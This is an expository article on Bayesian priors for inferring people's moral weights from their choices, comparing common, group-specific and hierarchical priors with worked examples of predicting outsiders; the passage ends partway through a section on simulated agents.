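# Shared and Group-Specific Priors for Learning Individual Moral Values

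## Moral values as weights, and the choice of a prior

Two people can share the same moral concerns but weigh them differently. One hires his brother out of duty, while another considers the same hire corrupt. To predict what someone will do, an observer has to estimate how that person balances such concerns, usually from a handful of choices. Psychologists and computer scientists treat this as a statistical problem. They give each person a set of *moral weights*, numbers for how much the person counts each consideration, and infer them from the person's choices. When the choices are few, the estimates depend heavily on the *prior*, the observer's initial assumption about how weights vary among people. An observer can use one prior for everyone or a different one for each group, and the two lead to different expectations about strangers.

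*Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) describes a laboratory task that has this form. An agent chooses between getting more money while an anonymous receiver gets more electric shocks, and getting less money while the receiver gets fewer shocks. An observer predicts each choice and then learns whether the prediction was right. Suppose the observer has seen a stranger turn down 5 extra pounds that would have meant 10 extra shocks for the receiver, then take 10 extra pounds that meant 5 extra shocks. The next offer is 8 extra pounds for 8 extra shocks.

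Yu and colleagues describe such choices with a single moral weight, harm aversion, written $\kappa$. The harmful option is worth $(1-\kappa)\Delta m - \kappa\Delta s$ more than the alternative, where $\Delta m$ is the extra money and $\Delta s$ the extra shocks. If the stranger chooses without error, the refusal puts $\kappa$ above 1/3 and the acceptance puts it below 2/3. The stranger's response to the new offer depends on whether $\kappa$ is above or below 1/2, which the earlier choices do not determine.

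### From choices to weights

Most moral choices involve more than one consideration. The usual model adds them up:

$$u_i(x) = \sum_k w_{ik}\, f_k(x)$$

Here $f_k(x)$ measures how much of consideration $k$ is present in outcome $x$, $w_{ik}$ is the weight person $i$ gives it, and the sum $u_i(x)$ is the *utility* of the outcome for that person. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies this form to the Moral Machine, a web application that asks people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The considerations are features of the people at risk, such as being old, being a doctor or crossing on a red light. If a respondent saves a female doctor rather than a man, that one answer gives evidence about the weights on doctors and on women but cannot separate them.

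Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, attach the weights to relationships instead. They use six: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (particular people with whom one cooperates) and indirect reciprocity (members of a wider cooperative community). How much a person cares about another is the sum of the weights of all the relationships between them, plus a term for special attachments. This helps an observer generalise to new people. For example, an observer who has learned that a woman gives kin a high weight already has a good idea of how she will treat a cousin who has just arrived.

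People don't always take the option with the higher utility, so the model needs a rule that turns utilities into probabilities. Nearly all of this literature uses the same one, which goes by the names Luce choice rule, softmax and logit:

$$P(i \text{ chooses } A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,[u_i(A)-u_i(B)]}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow utility. At zero, the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, they choose the better option almost every time. As Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Child as Econometrician*, the same rule also describes people who always choose what they value most but respond partly to features the observer cannot see, given a suitable distribution for the value of those features. Doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices reveal only the relative sizes of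 the weights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore fix the scale by making each person's weights sum to one.

Bayes' rule then runs the model in reverse:

$$P(w_i \mid \text{choices}) \;\propto\; P(\text{choices} \mid w_i)\; P(w_i)$$

Story, Smith and colleagues (2023) explain the terms in *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation*. The prior, $P(w_i)$, is the observer's belief before seeing any data. The likelihood, $P(\text{choices} \mid w_i)$, is the probability of those choices if the weights were $w_i$. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities add to one, is the posterior, the belief the observer should hold after seeing the data.

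The stranger with the shocks shows how much the prior can matter. Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and that two observers both think $\kappa$ is either 0.4 or 0.6. The two observed choices have a joint probability of about 0.72 under either value, so each observer's posterior is the same as their prior. The first observer believes that four people in five have the lower value, and so gives a 70% chance that the stranger accepts 8 pounds for 8 shocks. The second believes that four in five have the higher value, and gives a 30% chance. If the stranger does accept, the first observer's confidence in the lower value rises from 80% to 95% and the second's from 20% to 55%. This one informative choice narrows the gap between them from 60 to 40 percentage points.

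I chose those offers to balance exactly, but real choices are often nearly as uninformative.

 

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had 83 people predict the choices of four programmed agents dividing payoffs between themselves and another person. When an option gave the chooser 4 units more and the other person 2 units more, the utilitarian, selfish and competitive agents all took it, and only the fourth, built to harm itself, refused. In a separate simulation of 945 pairs, artificial observers watched artificial choosers for 24 rounds, which is far more choices than an observer usually sees a stranger make. The observers' final estimates of the choosers' altruism correlated with the true values at 0.89, or about 0.80 when the observer had a narrow prior and the chooser was erratic.

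### Four priors

In 2017, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues raised the question of which prior to use and described four. In the simplest model, they wrote, each individual's weights are generated independently from a common prior, which reflects a belief in some "universal human nature". They instead adopted a model in which a person's weights come from a distribution specific to the person's group. The observer does not know the average of that distribution, the *group norm*, and has to infer it together with the members' weights. They also mentioned a single norm for everybody, and group norms that themselves vary around something universal.

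| Prior | Where person $i$'s weights come from | What one person's choices reveal about another |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed common prior | $w_i \sim N(\mu_0, \Sigma_0)$, with both terms set in advance | Nothing |
| Single learned norm | $w_i \sim N(m, \Sigma)$, with $m$ estimated from everyone | Something about every other human |
| Group-specific prior | $w_i \sim N(m_g, \Sigma_g)$, with each group's $m_g$ estimated separately | Something about members of the same group only |
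| Layered prior | $w_i \sim N(m_g, \Sigma_g)$ and $m_g \sim N(M, T)$, with $M$ estimated from all groups | More about the same group, less about other groups |

$N$ stands for a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a given centre and spread. $\Sigma_g$ is the *within-group covariance*, which describes how widely members of group $g$ differ on each weight and which of their weights rise and fall together. $T$ is the *between-group variance*, the spread of the group norms around the human average $M$.

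Writers use "universal prior" for both the fixed common prior and the single learned norm, and sometimes for the top layer of the layered prior. This invites confusion because the first two differ in whether observing some people changes what an observer expects of others. The centre of a fixed common prior never moves, so studying a thousand people does not change what the observer expects of the next one. Kim and colleagues built this version as a benchmark for their own model, and note that inferring one respondent's values then "provides no insight about the values of another". With a single learned norm, the observer does not know the centre and learns about it from everybody's choices, so studying the thousand people does change what the observer expects of the next.

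Neither assumption implies the stronger claim that everyone has the same weights. Lucas and colleagues use that claim to explain a finding about toddlers. Repacholi and Gopnik had an adult show pleasure at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, in front of children who mostly preferred crackers, and then ask for some food. Only 12.5% of the 14-month-olds' offers were broccoli, against 69% of the 18-month-olds'. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the younger children may be reasoning well from little data. A few observations favour the simple hypothesis that all people like the same things, because a more flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over many patterns that are never observed. Once a child has seen enough differences between people, the flexible hypothesis becomes more probable. In their model, this hypothesis draws each person's preferences from a fixed common prior, so the child's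 own liking for crackers is no longer evidence about the adult's.

The practical attraction of a learned centre is *pooling*, the use of other people's choices to improve the estimate for one person. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), a study of choices about giving, uses a model of this kind, and gives the usual reason: pulling individual estimates part of the way towards the group mean reduces overfitting and improves predictions of new choices. If each choice gave a noisy direct reading of a single weight, the pooled estimate would be

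$$\hat w_i = \lambda\,\bar y_i + (1-\lambda)\,m, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2/n}$$

where $\bar y_i$ is the average of the person's $n$ readings, $m$ the centre of the prior, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the weight among people and $s^2$ the noise in one reading. Suppose people differ with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a reading has a noise of 0.3. After 3 choices the person's own record gets a quarter of the say and the average gets the rest. After 27 choices the proportions are reversed. A fixed common prior also pulls estimates towards its centre, but since other people's choices never inform that centre, this is not pooling.

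Pooling helps only if the average describes some of the people pooled. If half of a population has a harm aversion of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, the average of 0.5 describes no one. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model of judgments about humanitarian aid, raises this objection to fitting one utility to many cultures, because the result could be a rule that none of them holds. The objection is strongest when a learner gives everyone identical weights. With a single learned norm, individuals can still differ, so a long enough record can correct the error, but the learner has only the misleading average to go on for a stranger with no record.

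A model can also learn from little data by using the covariance between moral weights. In Kim and colleagues' example, a culture that values infants highly should also value pregnant women highly, so evidence about one weight is evidence about the other. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues left out covariance for simplicity, and did not let the amount of variation differ between groups. They noted that a fuller model could learn both, and so could learn that some groups are more morally diverse than others.

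A group norm in this sense is the group's average weight on a value, not a rule. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) reports evidence that people understand social norms as constraints shared across agents, whereas preferences belong to individuals. A group can have an average weight on kin without having any rule about kin, and it can have a rule that most members quietly break.

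### Three kinds of outsider

An *outsider* is a person who does not belong to the group from which the observer has most of its observations. Suppose a woman has spent her life in one town and knows a few families from the next valley. She has some evidence about the valley's norm, though not much, so a stranger from there is a member of a known group. A stranger from a country whose people she has never met is a member of a group never observed. Even if she knows the country's name, she has seen no choices by its members. A stranger who writes to her anonymously is a person whose group is unknown and might come from the valley, the distant country or her own street.

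With the anonymous writer, unlike the foreigner, the observer has to guess the group as well as the weights. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2025) models observers who do this. They sort the people they have watched into hidden groups with similar preferences, then use visible features to place an unfamiliar person in one of them. A vegan in a restaurant has reason to do something similar, because a committed carnivore's order would be a bad one to copy even if the carnivore knows the menu well.

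Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assumed that the learner can see who belongs to which group, but acknowledged that real memberships overlap and that some are invisible. The norms of a person's nationality, religion and profession may conflict, so using a group-specific prior requires deciding which group counts. The learner may also be able to infer a stranger's group from their first few choices, then use it to better estimate the rest of their values.

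### What people value and what is right

All four priors are claims about what people value, not about what is right. An observer can believe that nearly everyone puts family first and that they are wrong to do so. Another can believe that groups differ enormously in their weights and that one group has the correct set. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model common sense, and they open their paper with a passage from Thomas Nagel's *The View From Nowhere* to the effect that common sense has the first word in ethics but not the last.

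The word "universal" is also ambiguous here. A person's values are universal in the sense of impartial if they give great weight to all people, relatives or not. A prior is universal if it assumes the same distribution of weights for everyone. A group-specific prior can therefore describe a community of strict impartialists, and a single learned norm shared by everyone can centre on favouring one's own kin.

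Even one person's moral choices and judgments can differ. Yu and colleagues distinguish between moral decisions, judgments of whether an act is right or wrong, and inferences about character, and they discuss hypocrites, who condemn a choice and make it anyway. Data in this field are not always separated in this way. The shock task records what people do when money is at stake, the Moral Machine records what they think a car should do, and the learner in the 2017 model uses both decisions and judgments. Weights estimated from decisions may predict judgments poorly, and vice versa.

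A prior is a factual claim, so it can be wrong. In a second experiment by Stanley and colleagues, people made choices about payoffs and predicted each other's choices. They correctly believed at first that self-interest played the largest role. But they also expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, when in fact the choosers' decisions showed that they minded being ahead more.

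## What each prior predicts about an outsider

The woman from the town wants to know how much a man from the next valley favours his relatives, and she has seen him make one relevant choice. The weight a person puts on kin ranges from 0 to 1. The norm is 0.40 in her town and 0.20 in the valley, and the average over all human groups is 0.30. The man's choice gives her a noisy reading of 0.10. These numbers are illustrative and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The formulas work for any values, but real variances have to come from data.

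### One choice by a man from the valley

The layered prior, with noise added to the reading, links the human average to the choice:

$$m_g \sim N(M, T), \qquad w_i \sim N(m_g, \sigma^2), \qquad y \sim N(w_i, s^2)$$

Let $M = 0.30$, and let the variance between norms be $T = 0.01$, the variance within a group $\sigma^2 = 0.03$, and the noise variance of a reading $s^2 = 0.04$. The standard deviations are 0.10, 0.17 and 0.20, so members of one group differ from each other more than the group norms do.

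Whichever prior the woman uses, it comes down to a bell curve with some centre $c$ and variance $v$. Bayes' rule multiplies that curve by the likelihood of the reading:

$$P(w \mid y) \;\propto\; \exp\left[-\frac{(w-c)^2}{2v} - \frac{(y-w)^2}{2s^2}\right]$$

Her best estimate is the value of $w$ at the peak. There the derivative of the exponent is zero, so $(w-c)/v = (y-w)/s^2$, and solving for $w$ gives

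$$\hat w = c + \frac{v}{v+s^2}\,(y-c)$$

This has the same form as the pooling formula for a single reading. The more widely she thinks people vary, the further she moves from the centre of the prior towards the reading.

With one distribution for all humans, the prior is centred on 0.30. A person can differ from that average because his group differs from it and because he differs from his group. These two differences are independent, so their variances add up to 0.04. That equals the variance of the noise in the reading, so she moves her estimate halfway to the reading and ends at 0.20. If she uses the valley's norm instead, she starts at 0.20 and only the variance within the group remains, so she moves 43% of the way to the reading and ends at 0.157. If she wrongly treats the man as one of her own people, she starts at 0.40 and ends at 0.271.

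| Prior for the man's weight | Centre | Variance | Estimate | Typical error for valley people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human distribution | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.200 | 0.141 |
| The valley's norm | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.157 | 0.131 |
| The town's norm, wrongly applied | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.271 | 0.174 |

The last column is the root-mean-square error she would make over many people from the valley if she saw one choice by each. Using the right norm lowers the error a little, and using the wrong one raises it by about three times as much. Even the wrong norm is better than no prior, because taking each reading at face value gives an error of 0.20.

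After ten readings that average 0.10, the three estimates are much closer together, at 0.118, 0.112 and 0.135. The choice of prior therefore matters mainly for people the observer has barely seen, as is usually the case with outsiders.

The normal distribution is only an approximation here. With a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20, it puts about 7% of people below zero, where values have no meaning on this scale. The rescaling that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use rules out negative weights, and using it would change the exact figures above.

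### Visitors from a country she has never observed

Now suppose that a traveller arrives from a country whose people the woman has never met. With a layered prior, she can still say that the country's norm probably lies within 0.10 or so of the human average, and that the traveller lies within 0.17 or so of the norm. Averaging over all the norms the country might have gives

$$w_i \sim N(M,\; T + \sigma^2) = N(0.30,\; 0.04)$$

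For the first person from an unseen group, the layered prior gives the same predictions as a single human distribution with the same mean and total variance, and no amount of data about that person alone can distinguish the two. Treating a complete stranger as "human" or as "a member of some culture I don't know" therefore makes no numerical difference.

They part when a second traveller arrives from the same country. Suppose the woman has got to know the first one well and is sure that his weight on kin is 0.10. If all people are independent draws from one known human distribution, he has taught her nothing about his compatriot, and she expects 0.30. Under the layered prior the two travellers share a norm, so their weights have a covariance of $T$. The prediction is

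$$E(w_2 \mid w_1) = M + \frac{T}{T+\sigma^2}\,(w_1 - M) = 0.30 + \frac{0.01}{0.04}(0.10-0.30) = 0.25$$

If one traveller gives a value low weight, the norm in his country is more likely to be low too. The learner moves her estimate of that norm only a quarter of the way towards his weight, because he may well be unusual for his country.

With $n$ known members of the country, the share of trust she should place in their average, rather than in the human average, is

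$$\frac{T}{T+\sigma^2/n} = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.03/n}$$

She moves 25% of the way from her prior expectation to the members' average after seeing one member, 50% after three and 75% after nine. If those members average 0.10, she expects 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 from the next one. She moves halfway when $n = \sigma^2/T$. If she has only one noisy reading of each member, the noise adds to the variance within the group, raising the total from 0.03 to 0.07, and these percentages drop to 12.5%, 30% and 56%.

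An observer can improve on the human average for a country she has never observed if she knows something relevant about it. *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling* (Gelman, 2005) gives an example from outside ethics, predicting radon levels in 919 houses across 85 Minnesota counties. Gelman removed each county in turn and predicted its average from the others. A model with one line for all counties had an error of 0.50 on the log radon scale, and a layered model had an error of 0.40. The layered model used soil uranium measurements for each county, while the single line used only whether a house had a basement. By the argument above, layering alone should not help with an unseen group, so the improvement probably comes from the uranium data. For moral weights, a country's religion or inheritance law might help in the same way. If such a feature explained half of the variance between norms, the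 variance for the first traveller would fall from 0.04 to 0.035.

These predictions treat the new country as a typical draw from the same population of groups as the old ones. If the woman has only observed farming communities and the traveller is a nomad, her estimates of $M$ and $T$ may both be wrong for him.

### An observer who has met only her own people

So far the woman has known the human average. If she has to learn it from experience, her estimate depends on whom she has watched. Suppose she learns a single norm from 90 townspeople and 10 people from the valley. Their weights average 0.38, with a variance of about 0.034. When the valley man gives his reading of 0.10, she now estimates his weight at 0.252 rather than 0.200.

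If she has only ever watched townspeople, the average is 0.40, the variance is 0.03 and her estimate is 0.271. She makes the same error as if she had wrongly applied the town's norm, although she believes she is using a fact about humanity. A fixed common prior centred on 0.30 would have avoided this error because her lopsided experience could not have moved it, but a fixed prior only helps if its centre is right.

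The layered prior gives a more cautious answer from the same experience. The woman knows the town's norm but not the human average, so 0.40 is her best guess for the valley's norm as well, though she expects the two norms to differ. Each norm varies around the human average with variance 0.01, so the difference between two norms has variance 0.02. A valley man's weight therefore has a variance of 0.05 around 0.40. She starts from 0.40, as the parochial observer does, but relies more on what the man does, and her estimate is 0.233.

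That answer depends on a value for $T$, which she can't learn from one group. If $T$ were zero, her estimate would be 0.271. If $T$ were very large, she would ignore her town and use the reading of 0.10 as her estimate. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, explains that with one or two groups, a flat prior on the standard deviation between groups leads to an infinite estimate and so to no pooling. Gelman considers this reasonable in a sense, because it is hard to decide from one or two groups how much to pool, but awkward, because the decision no longer depends on the data.

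A second group doesn't help much in estimating $T$. Suppose the woman knows the norms of the town and the valley exactly. Their sample variance is 0.02, but a standard 95% confidence interval for $T$ runs from 0.004 to about 20. A weight between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25, so the interval narrows to between 0.004 and 0.25. Within that range, the first traveller she knows from a new country could still count for anywhere from 12% to 89% of her prediction about the next.

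With eight groups, the choice of prior matters less than with fewer, but it still affects the results. Gelman reanalyses eight experiments on coaching for the SAT, an American college admissions test scored from 200 to 800. With a flat prior on the standard deviation between schools, values up to about 20 points were plausible, and larger values were possible. Another common prior, also intended to be uninformative, gave lower values and pulled the schools' estimates closer together. Data can make a variance of exactly zero very improbable but can never rule it out.

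Layers are still worth using despite these problems. *Fitting multilevel models when the number of groups is small* (2019), a blog post on the same problem, warns that the default flat prior can cause "all sorts of havoc" and recommends thinking hard about how large the effects could be. Gelman suggests a prior that allows small variances and makes very large ones unlikely without excluding them. For moral weights, the scale itself sets a limit, as the 0.25 above shows. Someone who has met only one people has to assume how much peoples differ, and their predictions about outsiders will largely reflect that assumption.

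### Using one weight to predict another

The woman may have seen how the valley man treats his relatives but not how he treats fellow villagers. The covariance between the two weights tells her how far she can predict one from the other. Measure each weight by its distance from the group norm in standard deviations, and call these distances $z_1$ and $z_2$. With a correlation of $\rho$ between them,

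$$E(z_2 \mid z_1) = \rho z_1, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(z_2 \mid z_1) = 1-\rho^2$$

Suppose the correlation between the weights on kin and on the in-group is 0.8 in her town. If a townsman's weight on kin is 1 standard deviation above the norm, she should expect his weight on the in-group to be 0.8 standard deviations above the norm. The variance falls from 1 to 0.36, even though she has not seen him make any choices about the in-group.

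She then applies the same prior to a man from the valley, where the two weights are unrelated. His weight on kin is also 1 standard deviation above his group's norm, so she again predicts an in-group weight of 0.8 with a variance of 0.36. Among valley men like him, the in-group weight actually has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Her 95% interval, from -0.38 to 1.98, contains the actual weight for only about 62% of them. She expects an average squared error of 0.36, but the actual average is 1.64, which is worse than the 1.00 she would have had by ignoring the correlation.

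This mistake can be harder to notice than a wrong norm. She might know the valley's average weights perfectly and still be wrong about which values go together. The mistake also makes her more confident, so she is less inclined to look for further evidence.

A learner can avoid the error by estimating a separate covariance for each group, but that takes a lot of data. The six weights of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues have six variances and fifteen correlations, so each group would need 21 numbers in addition to its six averages. Their requirement that weights sum to one also forces some trade-off, since a person who gives more to kin has less left for everybody else. The covariance of the norms is hard to estimate too. Chung, Gelman and colleagues (2015) report in *Weakly Informative Prior for Point Estimation of Covariance Matrices in Hierarchical Models* that, with few groups, maximum-likelihood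 estimates of how group-level coefficients vary together are often degenerate, with a variance of zero or a perfect correlation. They recommend adding a prior or a penalty that keeps the estimate away from these extremes.

Correlations between groups are also a poor guide to correlations within them. Suppose the town's norms are 0.40 for both kin and in-group, and the valley's are 0.20 for both, while within each place the two weights are unrelated. Someone who pools equal numbers of people from both places and ignores where they live will find a correlation of 0.25, which comes entirely from the difference between the places. An observer with a single distribution for all humans would use that correlation to predict one of a valley man's weights from the other, even though the two are unrelated within the valley.

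The relation between two variables can even have opposite signs within groups and between groups. Gelman found that within a given Minnesota county, houses with basements had about twice as much radon as houses without. Yet, other things equal, counties with more basements tended to have lower baseline levels, though that estimate was only about two standard errors from zero. He warns that if the data were social, it would be easy to read a causal story into such a pattern. Similarly, if in a survey, countries that value kin highly also value the in-group highly, it doesn't follow that a person in one of those countries who is unusually devoted to kin is also unusually devoted to the in-group.

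### Learning how alike the members of a group tend to be

How much the woman should rely on one known member of an unseen country to predict another depends on the ratio between $T$ and $\sigma^2$. If the total variance stays at 0.04 but the split is reversed, so that norms have a variance of 0.03 and members 0.01, the prediction for the first traveller does not change. But once she knows that his weight is 0.10, she should expect 0.15 from his compatriot instead of 0.25. To predict people from a new group, she therefore needs to know how uniform groups usually are, which she can learn from other groups.

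Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, explain how. They take the term *overhypothesis* from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who illustrated it with bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white. One black marble from a new bag then suggests that all the marbles in that bag are black. This inference relies on the overhypothesis that each bag is uniform in colour, which is a belief about bags in general.

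Their model describes each group by the proportion $\theta$ of its members who have some feature. Two numbers govern how $\theta$ varies. The average proportion across groups is $\beta$, and $\alpha$ sets how mixed each group is: when $\alpha$ is small, nearly everyone in a group is alike. If the learner has seen one member of a new group, and that member has the feature, the expected proportion is

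$$E(\theta_{\text{new}}) = \frac{1+\alpha\beta}{1+\alpha}$$

Kemp and colleagues apply this to a task in which people imagined meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an unfamiliar island tribe. People concluded that most of the tribe were brown-skinned but were much less willing to say that most were obese. To reproduce the background knowledge behind these answers, the researchers gave the model data on 20 members from each of 20 tribes. Everyone in a tribe had the same skin colour, which was brown in half the tribes and white in the other half. Obesity rates ranged from 10% to 40% across tribes.

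After this training and the observation of one brown-skinned member of a new tribe, the expected proportion of brown-skinned people in that tribe was 0.99. A comparison model with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed in advance at 1 and 0.5, in effect a fixed common prior for groups, gave 0.75, as the formula does. This model would have given 0.75 whatever the other tribes looked like. Obesity needs a larger $\alpha$. A value of 14 matches the spread of the four rates, and with $\beta$ at 0.25, observing one obese member raises the formula's estimate only from 0.25 to 0.30.

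Moral weights could work like this too. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that a learner might expect all groups to value kin highly but to differ a good deal in how much they value the in-group. That learner would have a small $T$ for kin and a large one for the in-group. It would then learn little about a country from one traveller's devotion to his brothers, but it could learn a lot from his attitude to fellow citizens, provided that people within a country tend to share that attitude.

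How the learner spreads its observations also matters. Kemp and colleagues simulated 64 draws from uniform bags and varied the number of bags. The model became most confident that bags are uniform with two marbles from each of 32 bags. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, it could predict draws from those two bags well but could conclude little about bags in general. With one marble from each of 64 bags, it learned nothing about uniformity.

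The normal model has the same property. Half the squared difference between two members of a group is, on average, $\sigma^2$, so we can estimate the variation within groups from pairs. With only one member from each group, we can estimate the total variance, $T + \sigma^2$, but not how it splits between the two terms. A traveller who meets one person in each of sixty countries can therefore learn how much people vary, but not whether nationality has anything to do with it. She would learn much more about the role of nationality by meeting two people in each of thirty countries.

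An observer can even learn about groups in general before learning about any particular group. In another simulation, the model received one pair of marbles from each of 32 bags. Ten pairs matched and 22 were mixed. The model inferred with fair confidence that bags are usually mixed, though its estimates of each bag's contents remained uncertain. Likewise, an observer who has brief contact with many communities could learn that they tend to be morally diverse, and so know not to judge a new community by the first person she meets.

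The top of the hierarchy still needs an assumption. Kemp and colleagues use a simple prior on $\alpha$ that weakly favors uniform groups. They acknowledge that no such model can work without initial assumptions, but claim that the assumptions at the top can be much simpler than the ones they replace.

### When the observer doesn't know the group

For the anonymous letter writer, a *mixture model* keeps both the town and the valley open as possibilities:

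$$P(w) = \sum_g \pi_g\, N(w;\, m_g, \sigma^2)$$

Here $\pi_g$ is the probability that the writer belongs to group $g$ before she reveals anything about her values. A reading $y$ changes these probabilities in proportion to how well each group predicts it:

$$P(g \mid y) \;\propto\; \pi_g\, N(y;\, m_g, \sigma^2+s^2)$$

The observer then makes an estimate for each group and averages the two, weighting each by the probability that the writer belongs to that group. Suppose the two places are equally likely at first and the reading from the letter is 0.10. The probability that the writer is from the valley rises from 50% to 64%. The estimate is 0.157 if the writer is from the valley and 0.271 if she is from the town, so the weighted average is 0.198.

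The single human distribution gave 0.200. This is close to the mixture's result because the mixture has the same mean (0.30) and total variance (0.04), and the two groups overlap so much that their sum looks almost like one bell curve. When groups are this similar, there is little benefit in inferring a person's group from a single choice about kin.

The result changes when the groups are far apart, as in the earlier population split between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose the variance within each half is 0.01 and the reading is 0.4. A single distribution with the same mean and variance as the whole population gives an estimate of 0.43, a value that is rare in both groups. The mixture gives a 77% chance that the person's weight is near 0.24 and a 23% chance that it is near 0.72. An observer who has to name one number can say 0.35, but for most purposes it is more useful to keep both possibilities in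 mind and ask a question that separates them.

Often the observer does not know how many groups there are, either. One common solution is the Chinese restaurant process, in which each new person joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the twenty-first person has about a 2% chance of starting a new group before the observer has seen any of their choices, and unusual choices raise that chance.

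Kemp and colleagues use this process one level higher, to sort categories into kinds that have their own patterns of variation. They gave their model two examples from each of four categories. In two categories the examples were solid and matched in shape, and in the other two they were non-solid and matched in material. The model was not told how many kinds there were, but it separated objects from substances and extended new object categories by shape and new substance categories by material. Applied to moral weights, this would let a learner discover that some kinds of community, such as monasteries, are uniform and others, such as port cities, are diverse, instead of using one value of $\sigma^2$ for all of them.

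Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) test how much such clustering helps in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*. They model preferences as rankings that may leave some items unordered. A coupling parameter sets how closely each group's ranking follows a shared one, from 0 for unrelated groups to 1 for identical groups, without changing the overall spread. They simulated ten judges in three hidden groups, with each judge ranking sets drawn from ten items. They scored the recovered preferences with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and invented relations.

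At a coupling of 0.2, clustering improved F1 by 0.16 to 0.53 over a model that gives everybody the same underlying ranking. At 0.9, the improvement was 0.05 to 0.12. These figures probably overstate the advantage over a single learned norm, which allows individuals to differ. The simulated data also came from the clustering model itself. Still, the gains were large when the groups were far apart and small when they were close, as one would expect from the arithmetic of the mixture.

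The number of groups can be uncertain even when clustering helps. In one of the settings with a coupling of 0.9, the model found five groups on average where there were three. Li and colleagues also analysed 46 listeners who each made 30 comparisons between sounds, and found five clusters under one assumption about how people make errors and six under another. An observer who sorts strangers into moral communities this way should not take the communities too literally. The observer may also meet an outsider who fits none of them. In Goodman's marble example, someone who has learned that each bag holds marbles of a single colour will draw a green marble and expect more green ones, but someone who has learned that each bag is all black or all white will not know what to expect. Similarly, an observer who uses a mixture over known groups will not know what to expect from the outsider unless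 the mixture can create new groups.

### When group norms cost more than they bring

Suppose the woman wants to predict the next person from a country before that person has made any choices. She can use the human average, the average of the people she already knows from that country, or the layered combination of the two. Each option has the following expected squared error.

| Members already known | Human average alone | Members' average alone | Layered combination |
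|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.0375 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.0350 |
| 9 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.0325 |

A group norm estimated from the members alone has an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$, while ignoring the group adds $T$ to the error. The separate norm is therefore worth using only when $n$ is greater than $\sigma^2/T$, which is 3 in this example. With one noisy reading per member, the threshold rises to 7. Even perfect knowledge of the norm would only reduce the error to 0.030, because people within the country still differ.

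The same thing happened when Gelman used the radon data to predict individual houses in counties he had already observed. A single line for all counties had an error of 0.84. Separate lines for each county did slightly worse, at 0.86, even though he had excluded cases where a county had too few houses to fit a line. The layered model had the lowest error, 0.79. One county had only two measurements, and its separate estimate was implausibly high.

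In the table, the layered combination is never worse than either alternative, but this is guaranteed only on average and with the right values of $T$ and $\sigma^2$. Suppose the woman thinks that countries are uniform and gives one known member 75% weight instead of 25%. Her expected error would be 0.0475, and she would have done better to use the human average. The problem with few groups therefore matters in practice, since an observer who has met two or three peoples can easily be that wrong about how uniform they are.

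When the variance between groups is small, estimating each group's norm takes many members and improves predictions little. If $T$ were 0.001 and $\sigma^2$ were 0.039, the total would still be 0.04, but a separately estimated norm would need more than 39 known members to beat the human average. Even perfect knowledge of the norm would reduce the squared error by 2.5%. For a weight like this, a single learned norm is the sensible choice even if the groups differ. The best choice can vary by weight, so a learner might reasonably use group norms for the in-group weight and a single norm for the kin weight.

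Labels also have to be reliable. For the valley man, the expected squared error was 0.0171 with the right norm, 0.0302 with the town's norm and 0.0200 with the human distribution. If the woman trusts her labels completely, they have to be right more than 78% of the time to help with people from these two places. For two groups picked at random, whose norms are usually closer together, the figure is 56%. A mixture model lowers the risk by treating the label as evidence rather than as fact. An accent that identifies valley people 70% of the time sets $\pi_g$ at 0.7, and the man's own choices then update that weight.

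## Tests on simulated agents and on Moral Machine choices

In their 2017 simulation, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave the learner information about how widely people differ within a group and, usually, which group each person belonged to. The learner had to work out the group norms itself.

### Twenty simulated agents

The simulated society has 20 agents in two groups of ten. Each agent has one relative and its own weights on the six principles. Some agents have reciprocal ties with specific other agents or belong to a wider cooperative community. The learner is given who is related to whom, but has to infer the reciprocal ties and the cooperative community from what the agents do.

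The agents make two kinds of choice. In one, an agent either does nothing or gives up $A$ units of welfare so that somebody else gains $A+B$. $A$ and $B$ are new random draws for each choice from an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. In the other, the agent's own welfare is not at stake, and she gives either $A$ to one person or $A+B$ to another. In half of these cases $B$ is zero, so the choice depends only on whom she values more.

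A little algebra shows how much the first kind of choice reveals. Let $r$ be the value the agent puts on a unit of the recipient's welfare, relative to a unit of her own. Ignoring noise, she helps when

$$r(A+B) > A, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad r > \frac{A}{A+B}$$

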